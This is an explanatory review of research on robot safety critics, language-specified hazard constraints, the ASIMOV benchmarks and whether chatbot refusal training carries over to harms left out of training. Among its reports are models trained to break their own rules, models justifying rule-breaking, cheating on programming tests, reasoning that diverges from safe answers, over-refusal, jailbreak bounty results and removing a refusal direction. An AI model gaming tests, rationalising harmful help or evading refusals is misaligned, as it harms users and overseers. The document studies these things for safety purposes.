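A four-legged robot first learned to walk at 0.3 meters per second and then had to reach 0.4. It fell about 5 percent of the time while learning the faster gait with the critic, roughly a third as often as without it. In another task, a robotic hand turning a cube dropped it less often with the critic than with any other method tested, but an unrestricted agent performed the task better. Both stages took place in simulation, so the tests don't show how well the critic would work on a physical robot.

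Discounting can also hide a slow disaster. If γ is 0.9, a failure that is certain to occur 30 steps later has a value of 0.04, which is below a threshold of 0.05. By the time the estimate rises above the threshold, it may be too late to recover.

A safety critic can protect a robot from dangers the robot has never met in the real world, provided the critic was trained on them beforehand. The safety proof by Srinivasan and colleagues assumes that the first stage of training covered every state and action that comes up later. A critic trained only on solid floors could still approve a step into an open shaft. They left the question of how to handle such unfamiliar inputs to future work.

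## Can a robot learn a hazard from a description of it?

People can train the delivery robot on examples of danger, but they can also describe the danger in words. A building manager who knows about the open elevator shaft could write, "Keep away from open elevator doors." The robot then has to turn the sentence into a penalty and recognize the doors when it reaches them. Researchers have built systems that do both in simple simulated worlds, and they can now use large models that interpret images to try this in ordinary rooms. A description can protect a robot from a danger it has never encountered, but only if someone already knows about that danger.

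### From a sentence to a penalty

Suppose a robot in a simple computer game stands in the middle of this map and receives the instruction "avoid the lava".

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Grass | Lava | Ball |
| Middle | Floor | Robot | Lava |
| Bottom | Floor | Water | Floor |

A program reads the sentence and makes a mask, which gives each square a 1 if the sentence forbids it and a 0 if it doesn't. Here, only the two lava squares get a 1. The program then looks up the square that each action leads to. Moving up or right gets a penalty of 1, and moving left or down gets none. If the sentence changes to "avoid the water", only moving down is penalized. The reward for the ball stays the same.

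Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, kept these costs separate from the reward. Their training method looks for the policy that

maximizes expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ h

where h is the limit that the sentence sets. "Avoid the lava" sets h to 0, while a warning that the robot's special shoes can survive five crossings sets it to 5. Yang and colleagues preferred a limit to a large negative reward, which can destabilize training or produce an agent that refuses to move. But the limit applies to an average. For the delivery robot, a limit of 0.01 falls per delivery would permit one fall in every hundred deliveries. The researchers left stricter guarantees to future work.

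### New wordings for old hazards

To test the method, Yang and colleagues built HazardWorld, a set of grid worlds and simulated robot tasks. Online workers wrote 984 warnings for the grid worlds and 2,381 for the robot tasks. Some warnings limited how often the agent could enter a hazard, and others told it to keep a minimum distance. A third kind, such as a ban on walking on water after walking on grass, took effect only after some event.

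The system has a constraint interpreter that reads the warnings and a policy network that chooses the actions.

1. The agent wandered at random, and the researchers recorded where it broke the current rule.
2. From these recordings, the interpreter learned to predict the mask and the limit h, given the sentence and the agent's view of the squares around it.
3. The policy network received the view, the mask and a running count of violations beyond the limit. It learned to collect objects while the interpreter supplied the costs.

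The interpreter had to come first because a policy that learned alongside it would have adapted to masks that were still wrong.

The test used new maps, 197 new sentences and a new task. A key that had added 3 points now subtracted 3, and the game no longer penalized violations. Across HazardWorld, the system earned up to 11 times as much reward as the alternatives and reduced violations by a factor of up to 1.8. One alternative fed the sentence and the view into a single network without a mask. In the grid world it broke the rules more often, and in most cases it didn't learn the new task well. Having a separate mask also let the agent follow several warnings at once, though it had trained with one at a time, because the program could add their masks together.

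These results show that an agent can follow a warning with new wording while doing a new task, but not that it can avoid a new hazard, because the grid contained lava, water and grass in both training and testing. The interpreter also learned what those words meant from an agent that kept walking into the hazards, so it had no way to learn what "elevator shaft" means without similar examples.

### Comparing the warning with the scene

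A language model trained on a wide range of text already contains some information about elevator shafts. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this information to replace the interpreter. Its method compares the warning with a written description of what the agent is doing.

GPT-3.5 first shortens the warning and removes ambiguity. A smaller language model then converts the short version into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Meanwhile, a program describes the agent's observation and action in words by filling in templates, and the smaller model converts this description into a second vector. The cost is

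1 if cos(warning, description) > T, and 0 otherwise

The cosine is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The threshold T was 0.4 in the grid world and 0.55 in a robot simulation. Suppose the manager's warning has a cosine of 0.7 with "the robot is moving toward open elevator doors" and 0.1 with "the robot is moving along a carpet". With either threshold, only the first action has a cost.

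The agent then learns to maximize its reward minus α times the predicted cost. α rises when violations exceed the limit designers have chosen and falls when they stay below it, so training finds a penalty large enough to enforce the limit. The method needs no ground-truth costs, meaning that no one has to write a program that determines when a violation has really occurred.

In the grid world, the method caught 98.0 percent of violations, and 89.8 percent of its alarms were correct. At those rates, it would miss 20 of every 1,000 violations and raise about 111 false alarms. Before Lou and colleagues trained the smaller model to recognize when two warnings forbid the same thing, the method missed 13.4 percent of violations. On a map covered in lava except for one winding path, shortening the warnings cut the agent's violations from 6.8 to 3.2 per game. Asking GPT-4 directly whether the agent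 had broken the rule worked better than asking GPT-3.5, but not as well as comparing vectors.

On some tasks, agents trained on the predicted costs broke fewer rules than agents trained on the true costs. Lou and colleagues suggest that the method mistook some safe but risky-looking actions for violations, such as walking along the edge of a cliff. That mistake is useful near a cliff, and the people who labeled the apple game deliberately counted such actions as violations. It is less useful if the robot's job is to close the elevator doors, because a description of that job could closely resemble the warning.

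The comparison also depends on the templates. If no template mentions a hole in the floor, the description of the scene will leave out the shaft, however much the language model knows about falling. The tests didn't include this problem, because each environment had three or four kinds of hazard and the program that wrote the descriptions could identify all of them.

### Showing the robot a picture

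Some hazards are easier to show than to describe. Suppose a robot has to sweep sweets across a table without pushing them into a certain area, which changes from day to day. *AnySafe*, by Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), lets the user specify the forbidden outcome with a picture of sweets in that area.

*AnySafe* is a safety filter that takes a picture of an outcome to avoid and uses a world model to predict whether a proposed action would make a similar outcome unavoidable. During training, the researchers repeatedly picked an image from the robot's recordings and treated it as the outcome to avoid. The filter therefore learned to avoid whatever outcome it was shown, so the user doesn't have to retrain it for each new picture.

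The filter needs a measure of how similar two scenes are, and the world model's own measure worked poorly. Agrawal and colleagues trained another network on images labeled with the objects' positions, so that scenes counted as similar when their objects were in nearly the same places. They then set a similarity threshold using a statistical method called conformal prediction. Suppose people have labeled 99 pairs of scenes as similar enough to count as the same failure, and the designers want to catch at least 90 percent of such failures. They rank the pairs from most to least similar and use the similarity of the 90th pair as the threshold. The 90 percent guarantee covers the comparison of scenes, but not errors in predicting where an action will lead.

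In a simulation, a car moving at constant speed had to stay out of a circle whose position a picture specified. The car started only from positions where it could stay safe. *AnySafe* succeeded from 92.4 percent of them, compared with 90.8 percent for a filter trained on one fixed circle and 83.6 percent for a version that used the world model's own measure of similarity. Letting a picture set the circle's position did little to reduce performance, but a filter that fails about once in 13 attempts is far from reliable enough to prevent catastrophes.

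The researchers then recorded 30 sweeps in which a real robot arm with a brush pushed objects toward a forbidden area, and repeated the same movements with the filter on. With the filter on, the objects came closer to the area than the user allowed less than 2 percent of the time. *AnySafe* also worked with a picture of an area between two others. Three older filters had each learned one fixed area, and none recognized the new one as forbidden.

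Agrawal and colleagues point out that the method has worked only with images from the world model's training data. A photograph of the open shaft might therefore not help a robot whose recordings show only closed doors. A single picture can also be ambiguous, since if it shows a shaft, a ladder and a yellow sign, the robot needs some other way to identify the hazard. The position labels resolved this ambiguity in the experiments, because the filter learned from them that only the objects' locations mattered.

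### Rules from hospital records

Someone writing a warning for every hazard in a home would need a long time and would probably forget some, but emergency departments already record how people get hurt. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, used hospital injury reports and images of real scenes to produce the ASIMOV Benchmark, a collection of 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions for robots. It tests semantic safety, which depends on what things are and how people use them, because a robot that avoids every collision could still put a plastic bowl on a hot stove.

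The researchers also used such data to generate robot constitutions, which are written lists of rules like those some developers give to chatbots. A model compares a proposed action with the rules and can reject it. The first draft of a rule is often too broad. For example, "never hand anyone a knife" would stop a robot from passing a knife to a cook, and a better version might let the robot offer the handle. Sermanet and colleagues automated this kind of amendment. With the best generated constitution, a model's judgments agreed with people's 84.3 percent of the time, more often than with human-written rules or no rules.

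*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second version, ASIMOV-2.0. Its accidents come from a US system that collects about 500,000 injury reports a year from roughly 100 hospitals. One report describes a three-year-old who had a pill from their grandmother's pill case in their mouth. A language model turned each report into a short scenario and proposed something a robot might do, such as telling the grandmother. Another model checked the quality. For a separate set of scenarios, a video generator produced five- to ten-second clips in which a safe situation becomes dangerous.

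Five people answered questions about each scenario, and the researchers removed scenarios where the answers differed too much. This makes the scores more reliable, but it excludes borderline cases that a robot would meet in practice. The finished test has 319 written scenarios, 287 videos and 164 images paired with a rule about what the robot can handle.

Hospital reports cover many accidents that a designer wouldn't think of. But they include only accidents that have already happened and that a doctor or nurse understood well enough to write down, so they can't reveal an unforeseen danger.

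### Knowing about danger and seeing it

Jindal and colleagues tested the leading models of September 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Choose the most likely injury in a written scenario | 92.3% correct on average for the three models |
| Judge whether that injury would be severe | 88.7% on average for the three models |
| Judge how an action would change the risk | 74% for the best model |
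| Judge how severe the injury would be after the action | 66% for the best model |
| Choose the last moment to prevent an injury in a video, to within half a second | 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Point only to objects that the robot's rule allows | Rule broken in 38.6% to 75% of cases, depending on the model |

The models had extensive knowledge of accidents, but they were less reliable when they had to judge an action or look at a scene. At recognizing risks, GPT-5 scored 40 percent lower on video than on text, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 27 percent lower. The written test also included a hint that there was a danger to look for, because the models had to choose the most likely of four injuries. A delivery robot approaching a pair of open doors would get no such hint.

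Timing is also difficult. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates of the last chance to intervene were off by about 0.75 seconds on average. A robot moving at one meter per second travels 75 centimeters in that time, which could take it over the edge of the shaft. Smaller models respond faster and can run on the robot itself, but they generally made more mistakes.

The low scores on the robots' own rules were partly due to training. Jindal and colleagues prepared 200 images with rules and taught a robotics model to list the objects, decide which ones broke the rule and then point to the others. They then used reinforcement learning to penalize the model for pointing to a forbidden object. After this training, the model broke the rules less often than any of the major models, and its written reasoning was half as long as before.

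*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a model that plans a robot's tasks and leaves the detailed movements to another model. The planning model outperformed its predecessor and other leading models at following physical safety rules and detecting people nearby. It stopped a humanoid robot when a person came close and resumed the work once the area was clear. In a separate test, it identified key moments in videos, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with an average error of 0.96 seconds.

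Google DeepMind introduced another test, ASIMOV-Agentic, at the same time. It measures whether the planning model refuses unsafe requests, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when it is uncertain (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Plaut and colleagues' theory requires a safe agent to ask for help, so this tests a more useful skill than naming an injury. The newest test, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, appeared in November 2026 and measures whether a robot's model resists attempts to talk it out of its safety rules. Gemini 4 Argon scored 99.5 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026). That score does not show whether the model would notice a physical hazard, such as a hole in the floor.

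Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that the feature that stops a robot when people are near is not a guaranteed safety-rated system, and the company combines it with physical and operational safeguards.

### Missing descriptions and missed hazards

A robot that follows written rules can enter the shaft because nobody wrote a rule about shafts, or because it had the right rule but mistook the dark opening for a doormat. Adding a rule can address the first failure, and better cameras and more training images can help the robot recognize the opening in the second, but neither remedy fixes the other failure.

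Suppose the rules describe 90 of the 100 hazards in a building, and the robot recognizes 80 percent of those. It will avoid 72. Better cameras could raise that number to 90 at most, because the rules don't describe the other ten.

HazardWorld and the tests by Lou and Agrawal and their colleagues can't measure how many hazards a robot's owner forgot to describe, because the researchers described every hazard before the test began. The same is true of the ASIMOV images that come with a rule. High scores on these tests would show that a robot can apply the descriptions it is given.

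Recognition can fail even when the rule is very specific. One ASIMOV image came with the rule that the robot's gripper was a simple clamp and couldn't hold objects that would rotate out of it because their weight was off-center. When asked to point to a safe place to grip, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all chose an unsafe one. They had the right description but didn't correctly apply it to the object's shape and weight.

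A model can also recognize the hazard and still give a dangerous answer. Another image showed a climbing rope with a smoking section. The rule forbade touching anything hot from friction, and the task was to point to things the robot could touch. Before the additional training, the robotics model correctly identified the smoking section as the part to avoid, then pointed to it. It had apparently misread the task as finding what was forbidden. A reward model that made the same mistake would give its highest scores to the actions it had correctly identified as dangerous.

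### Is "do not injure people" enough?

A general rule seems to cover hazards that no one has described. Lou and colleagues objected to hand-written cost functions because an engineer has to know about every harmful object in advance. A warning that mentions only lava has the same weakness, while "do not injure people" covers lava, elevator shafts and toxic vapor without naming them.

However, the general rule requires the robot to know much more. It only has to recognize lava to follow "avoid the lava", but to follow "do not injure people" it also has to predict that lava burns and that its own action will bring someone into contact with it. The model has to identify the hazards that the person writing the rule would otherwise have listed.

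The general rule could be enough for an unlabeled danger, such as mixing bleach with ammonia, because a language model's training text describes the result. The robot would still have to read the labels on the bottles and apply that information before it pours. The ASIMOV results suggest that this is the weaker step, since the models were better at recognizing a risk in a written scenario than at judging how an action would change that risk. The rule offers less protection against an unforeseen danger, such as the sealant's vapor, because the model would need some indication that a reaction was possible.

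The general rule also needs a limit, because almost everything a robot does carries some risk. A delivery robot could trip someone in an ordinary corridor, so it would never leave its dock if it rejected every action that could injure someone. If the rule allows actions with a predicted risk below one in a million, its protection depends on how accurately the model estimates very small probabilities. A model that has never encountered the vapor could estimate the risk as zero, and the rule would then let the robot continue.

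The rule is more demanding if it also covers harm that the robot fails to prevent, as the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics does. The robot that sees a child with a pill then has to act, and a wrong prediction could make it interfere when the child is in no danger.

A robot can use specific and general rules together. In the building with 100 hazards, the specific rules leave ten uncovered. If the robot could predict injuries from seven of those ten, adding the general rule would raise the number of hazards it avoids from 72 to at least 79. But the hazards missing from the list are likely to be the ones people know least about, and a model that learned from people's writing will probably predict those less accurately too.

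## Does refusal training in language models carry over to harms it left out?

Refusal training carries over to many harms it left out, but the protection is usually weaker than if the training had covered them. A rule such as "do not injure people" protects people around a robot only if what the robot's model has read about injuries affects what the robot does. The best evidence comes from chatbots, because their developers train them to decline harmful requests. Researchers can leave one kind of harm out of that training and count how often the chatbot still helps with it.

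### How models learn to refuse

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a single reward model often has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, describe a variant called Safe RLHF that separates them. People compare pairs of answers for helpfulness and again for harmfulness. Developers fit a reward model to the first set of choices and a cost model to the second, using the Bradley–Terry formula for both. The language model then learns to

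maximize expected reward − β × drift from the original model, subject to expected cost ≤ τ

where β sets the price of drifting and τ is the highest average cost allowed. If nobody compared answers about mixing bleach with ammonia, nothing in the labels ensures that the cost model gives them a high cost.

An average can also hide a few very bad answers. Chittepu and colleagues therefore ranked the costs of the trained model's answers and compared them, rank by rank, with the original model's. Their method can give the worst answers extra weight. On test prompts from the training dataset, 55 percent of answers were safe before safety training, 93 percent after Safe RLHF and 97 percent with a version of their method that counts only the highest costs. But the cost model that guided the training also graded these answers, so the figures can't reveal harms that the cost model fails to detect.

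Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in 2022 to replace many human labels with AI feedback. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method's first stage with a question about the best time of day to steal from a shop.

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers the question.
2. A model criticizes the answer according to the principles in a written constitution, and rewrites it.
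3. Developers train the chatbot on the original question and the rewritten answer.

In the full method, a model also judges which of two answers better follows the principles, and developers train a reward model on those comparisons. A broad principle can cover a harm that nobody listed, but someone has to supply requests that bring up the harm, and the reviewing model has to recognize it.

Deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a model to reason about a written policy before it answers. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) used a similar procedure as part of their training in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They gave a model a constitution, asked it questions to which one of the rules applied, and told it to consider the constitution while reasoning. They kept only the examples in which both the reasoning and the answer followed the rules. They then trained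 the model on these examples without showing it the constitution, so it had to learn to apply the rules from memory. A model trained this way could apply a general rule to a new harm if it notices that the rule is relevant.

Developers can also put a filter around a chatbot without changing the chatbot itself. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one that Sharma, Tong and colleagues built at Anthropic to block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

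1. The developers write a constitution that lists forbidden and permitted content. Their example for chemical weapons forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals and permits explanations of household chemicals.
2. A model without safety training writes requests and answers in every category.
3. The developers add translated, paraphrased and disguised versions of these examples.
4. One classifier learns to screen requests. Another screens the answer as the chatbot writes it, so the system can stop partway through.

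A harm outside the listed categories can get past this filter, because no step produces examples of it. Once someone identifies the harm, though, the developers can add a line to the constitution and generate new training data quickly.

### New disguises for a listed harm

Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that reliably gets past a chatbot's filter. The 405 people they invited spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on ten forbidden questions. Nobody got answers to all ten, even at half the detail an unprotected model would give. But this early filter refused far too many harmless requests. A later version, tested on chemical weapons, refused more than 95 percent of new jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 percent for the chatbot alone. It refused an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary traffic and needed 23.7 percent more computing.

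The result shows that a classifier can recognize new attempts at a harm listed in its constitution. Recognizing a harm that the constitution left out is a different ability.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the successor, whose first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula that takes the chatbot's internal activity as input. A second stage combines the probe with a separate classifier that examines the whole exchange. Of the four versions tested, this system used the least computing, and attackers found the fewest serious weaknesses in it per thousand queries. A probe could in principle use what the chatbot has learned about an unlisted harm, but the comparison tested resistance to attacks and did not test missing categories.

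Training other detectors on written rules has also had limited effect beyond the harms those rules cover. *UniGuard* (2026) added written safety policies to the training of a small safety classifier. The classifier's score rose from 64.78 to 70.26 on a test from the same policy domain but barely changed on two other tests. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) notes that LlavaGuard, an image classifier trained on several versions of a safety policy, still couldn't recognize harmful categories outside the fixed list that all the versions shared.

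In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a student model to match the judgments of teacher reward models, which explain their reasoning before choosing between two answers. Only the teachers saw written criteria, which for safety covered both helping with harm and refusing needlessly. The criteria raised average accuracy by 1.7 percentage points across 12 tests in mathematics, programming and safety, with the largest gain in safety. But the tests outside these areas covered conversation and writing, so they don't show whether the student could recognize a new kind of harm.

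### Leaving out a whole category

Del Pinal and colleagues ran a more direct test. They first trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, to follow instructions, without any safety training. They then trained 12 versions of it on 1,000 examples each, half of them ordinary helpful answers and half safe answers to harmful requests. The harmful requests were of many kinds for four versions, only about harassment for another four, and only for help with illegal activities for the last four. Within each group, every version followed a different constitution, based on consequences, duties, virtues or obedience to humans.

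The researchers chose two categories to withhold. Two AI models checked 700 harassment prompts for chemical or biological content, and the researchers removed the two that either model flagged. They checked 700 prompts about illegal activities for misinformation in the same way and found none. For the test, they used HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and asked each question five times. The ranges in the table cover the four constitutions.

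| Safety training | Withheld category | Harmful answers without safety training | After narrow training | After broad training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment only | Chemical and biological | 97.6% | 31.9–44.3% | 7.6–13.8% |
| Illegal activities only | Misinformation | 90.7% | 13.3–28.9% | 3.0–24.1% |

These results are strong evidence that refusal training carries over to harms it left out. For the same constitution, training on harassment alone achieved 60 to 78 percent of the reduction in harmful chemical and biological answers that broad training did. Training on illegal activities alone achieved 78 to 93 percent of broad training's reduction in misinformation.

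However, the remaining failures still make a harmful answer likely over repeated requests. With a failure rate of 32 percent, the chance of at least one harmful answer in ten independent requests is 98 percent. At 8 percent, roughly the rate for the best broadly trained models, the chance is 57 percent.

Models trained on illegal activities gave harmful answers to only 5 to 14 percent of the chemical and biological requests, about the same as the broadly trained models. This may overstate the transfer, because the researchers had screened those training prompts only for misinformation, and some may have involved dangerous chemicals. The withheld category also covered more ordinary requests than its name suggests, including one about where to buy party drugs.

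HarmBench also has a copyright category, which Del Pinal and colleagues excluded because even the broadly trained models did badly on it. They thought this was probably because the training prompts lacked good copyright examples. If so, refusal didn't carry over to this missing harm, and the reported averages don't include that failure.

### A new benchmark is not always a new harm

Chittepu and colleagues also tested models on HarmBench, which they hadn't used for training or for choosing between models. They had trained their reward and cost models on BeaverTails, a set of human judgments. Another AI model compared the answers and judged the Safe RLHF model less harmful than the original in 68.1 percent of comparisons and more harmful in 11.5 percent. Five of the seven versions that compared the whole range of costs beat Safe RLHF more often than they lost to it, though some of the differences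 were small compared with the variation between training runs.

Although the prompts were new, many of the harms were already in BeaverTails. It includes hate speech, misinformation, drugs and weapons, which overlap with HarmBench's harassment, misinformation, and chemical and biological categories. The experiment therefore shows that safety training carries over to harder and differently worded requests, but it provides little evidence about a withheld category. Comparing pairs of answers also doesn't show how many were harmful.

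A model can also do well on new harmful requests without recognizing any harm. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model learned to give the same refusal to every harmful prompt. After about 100 training steps, it reproduced the refusal almost perfectly on prompts it hadn't seen. But it learned to reproduce an unrelated sentence just as quickly. The model had apparently learned one output regardless of the details of the request.

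A useful test therefore needs harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Del Pinal and colleagues' models are less likely to have learned to give every request the same output, because they were trained on answers written for each request and on 500 ordinary helpful answers. But the harm rates don't show how many harmless requests the models refused.

### What the model already knows

The leading explanation for successful transfer is that a model learns what is harmful from its pretraining text, and refusal training teaches it to decline requests it recognizes as harmful. If the pretraining text describes a gas as deadly, training on a few hundred refusals of harassment requests might be enough to make the model decline to explain how to produce the gas.

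Researchers look for this knowledge in a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. They average the activations for harmful prompts and for similar harmless prompts, then subtract:

harm direction = average for harmful prompts − average for harmless prompts

They can then add the direction to the activations for a harmless prompt and see how the model's behavior changes. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used this kind of experiment in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* to show that models have distinct directions for harmfulness and refusal. Adding the harmfulness direction can make a model judge a harmless instruction to be harmful, while adding the refusal direction tends to make it refuse while still judging the instruction harmless.

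In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) studied when moral representations and refusal form, using 25 released versions of the open model OLMo-3 from different stages of its training. A simple classifier could separate moral from neutral text using any version's activations. The directions that represent moral content had almost stopped changing by the end of pretraining, and later training rotated them once without rebuilding them. The refusal direction had only a weak precursor in the pretrained model, with a cosine similarity of 0.155 between the two (1 would mean the same direction and 0 no overlap). Removing the refusal direction stopped the model from refusing but hardly affected its moral judgments.

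These results support the idea that refusal training attaches a new behavior to older knowledge, but they also suggest that the connection is narrow. Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of the activations between matched requests and measured how this changed the model's tendency to refuse. Refusal depended mainly on a single signal of harm, and about three quarters of what influenced refusal lay outside the model's representation of moral content. A model could therefore condemn an action when asked about it and still help someone carry it out. This experiment used only OLMo-3 and 42 pairs of requests, and a similar test suggested that Llama's refusals draw on broader moral content.

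### One harm signal or many?

Refusal training transfers more easily to a new category of harm if all harmful requests produce a common signal. Suppose a request about poison moves the model's activations 3 units along a general harm direction and 4 units along a direction specific to poisons. If the model refuses whenever movement along the general direction exceeds 2 units, it will refuse this request even if its safety training never mentioned poison. But it will comply with a request about another unfamiliar harm that moves the activations 1 unit along the general direction and 6 units along a direction specific to that harm.

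Real models have a shared signal, but it is only part of the mechanism. In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) calculated harm directions for 11 categories in three models and subtracted the part of each that matched the general direction. They then added the remainder to the activations for harmless requests.

In the Qwen model, the part specific to hate and harassment raised the share of harmless requests it judged potentially harmful by 60.6 percentage points, but caused refusals only 1 percent of the time. The part specific to illegal activity raised harmful judgments by only 5.1 points and caused refusals 7.1 percent of the time. These parts can therefore affect recognition and refusal by different amounts, and the balance varies by harm. This may help explain why categories withheld from training get some protection, but less than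 those included.

A model can similarly detect harm in a language without refusing as reliably as it does in English. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examined a multilingual model using English and several Indian languages. A classifier could identify the language from the activations in the first layer 99.6 percent of the time, but only 40 percent of the time from those in a middle layer, where the model detects harm in a way that the languages share. The model still refused unevenly across languages. The change that produces a refusal comes mostly in later layers and has almost no overlap with the harm direction.

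If the connection between detecting harm and refusing is weak, developers can try to strengthen it. *HARC* (2026) reports a training method that couples the harmfulness and refusal directions, and that improved safety without reducing general abilities. This could help when a model detects a harm but doesn't refuse, though it can't help if the model doesn't detect the harm.

The transfer may also involve more than a harm signal. Del Pinal and colleagues favor the hypothesis that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, and that later training selects one. They asked their models whether they would endorse a set of ethical statements. The model trained on duty-based answers to harassment requests agreed with 96 percent of the duty-based statements and 35 percent of the utilitarian ones. The model trained on consequence-based answers agreed with 32 percent of the duty-based statements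 and 84 percent of the utilitarian ones. Both had trained on the same requests, so the training had conveyed a particular outlook as well as a general habit of declining. A model with a consistent character could respond sensibly to a new harm, but only if it recognized the harm.

### When refusals lapse

Refusals can also fail for harms that the training covered. Khursheed and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on harmful requests. It gave no seriously harmful answers to the requests as originally worded, but when the same requests were put in another form, it gave such answers to 8 percent of them. The harm was unchanged, and the model evidently had some ability to refuse it.

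*Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) argues that ordinary refusal training makes too little use of what a model already knows. Its method trains models to reason through safety guidelines before answering. This improved their resistance to unfamiliar attacks, although the best existing methods did better against some of them.

Reasoning helps only if it affects the answer, and developers often reward only the final answer. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasoning and final answers of five models. In one test, Gemma4-8B recognized the harmful purpose and rejected it in 89 percent of its reasoning. An attack reduced that to 52 percent, while the share of safe final answers fell only from 99 to 97 percent.

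A model that gives safe answers without recognizing the harm may have learned a habit that fits familiar requests but is less likely to work for a new danger. A developer who checked only the answers would see almost no problem. Zhou and colleagues reduced the mismatch between answers and reasoning by rewarding safe reasoning as well as safe answers.

### Refusing harmless requests

A model can avoid every withheld harm by refusing everything, so false alarms matter here too. The later filter by Sharma and colleagues added about 3,800 refusals per million ordinary requests. That may be acceptable for blocking help with chemical weapons, but the number of refusals could grow if developers added a filter for every danger they could think of.

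In a LessWrong post about their research, Zhao and colleagues note that a model may refuse an instruction that it internally judges to be harmless. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that the activations for wrongly refused requests overlapped with those for harmless requests that the model answered. Weakening the general refusal direction reduced refusals of harmful requests from 68 to 20 percent, so it isn't a safe way to reduce false alarms.

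OpenAI has tried judging whether a model's answer is safe instead of having the model either help or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) reports that this maintained or improved safety in every harm category tested and made the models more helpful. A model can then give general safety information while withholding dangerous details. The approach could also catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question. But the reward model still has to recognize the harm in the answer, and more than half of the safety prompts in this research fell into one broad category, illicit behavior.

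### When training rewards the wrong thing

Narrow training can spread harmful behavior as well as refusals. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, could make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, which they called emergent misalignment. This suggests that a reward model's mistake about one danger could affect how the model trained on its scores behaves even in situations where those scores are correct.

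Khursheed and colleagues tested whether a good character could prevent such damage. They taught gpt-oss-20b a constitution with five rules, including ones against helping with serious harm and gaming evaluations. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for breaking one of these rules.

One experiment rewarded answers to harmful requests in an altered form while still requiring the model to refuse the original wording. Without character training, harmful answers to new requests in the altered form rose from 8 to 82 percent in 60 training steps. The character-trained models reached 60 percent by then and nearly caught up after 120 steps. Continuing to reward following the constitution on some of the other prompts held the final rate to 65 percent. The delay was about as long for a model whose constitution had no rule against harm, so it didn't depend on that rule.

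The character-trained models had learned the rules, but they also learned to justify breaking them. Ninety-two percent of their harmful answers followed reasoning that the rules didn't apply, compared with 34 percent for the model without character training. One character-trained model's reason was that a homemade knife was "just a small weapon".

The harmful behavior spread less than in the original work on emergent misalignment. The model without character training also gave more harmful answers to requests in a second altered form, but its responses to the original wording barely changed. In a separate experiment, rewarding the model for cheating on programming tasks raised its cheating rate on new programming tasks from 3 to 38 percent. Cheating on ordinary writing tasks rose only slightly, and the character-trained models still cheated less on those. Both good and bad training can therefore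 carry over, but not reliably enough for developers to assume that a model will behave well in cases its training left out.

### Harms that no text describes

All the harm categories withheld in these experiments were unlabeled dangers. Mistral-7B had no safety training on chemical and biological harm, but its pretraining text almost certainly discussed poisons, infections and weapons. Removing a harm from the pretraining text too would make the test much harder, but it is difficult to remove completely.

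Mixing bleach with ammonia is a good candidate for transfer, because a language model has read warnings about it, and safety training on other harms could be enough to connect those warnings to a refusal. The elevator shaft is less straightforward, because the request to deliver a parcel is harmless and the robot meets the danger only on the way. Refusal training teaches a model to judge requests and written answers, so developers would still have to connect that judgment to what the robot sees and does.

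The model hasn't learned that vapor from the floor sealant is dangerous. A request to drive down the newly sealed corridor resembles thousands of harmless ones, so it doesn't trigger the harm signal, and coupling that signal more tightly to refusal would make no difference.

A reasoning model that knew the ingredients might work out the reaction, but refusal training gives it no particular reason to investigate an ordinary corridor. Checking every combination of materials in the building before moving would greatly delay its deliveries.

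## Does it help to assume the worst when the objective is uncertain?

Assuming the worst helps if the system is still considering at least one explanation in which the unfamiliar thing is dangerous. Refusal training gave the delivery robot no reason to distrust the newly sealed corridor. A pessimistic robot whose evidence about the corridor also fits a disaster plans as though the disaster were real, even if it doesn't recognize the harm. For the same reason, it avoids many things that would have been harmless or good.

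### The written reward as evidence

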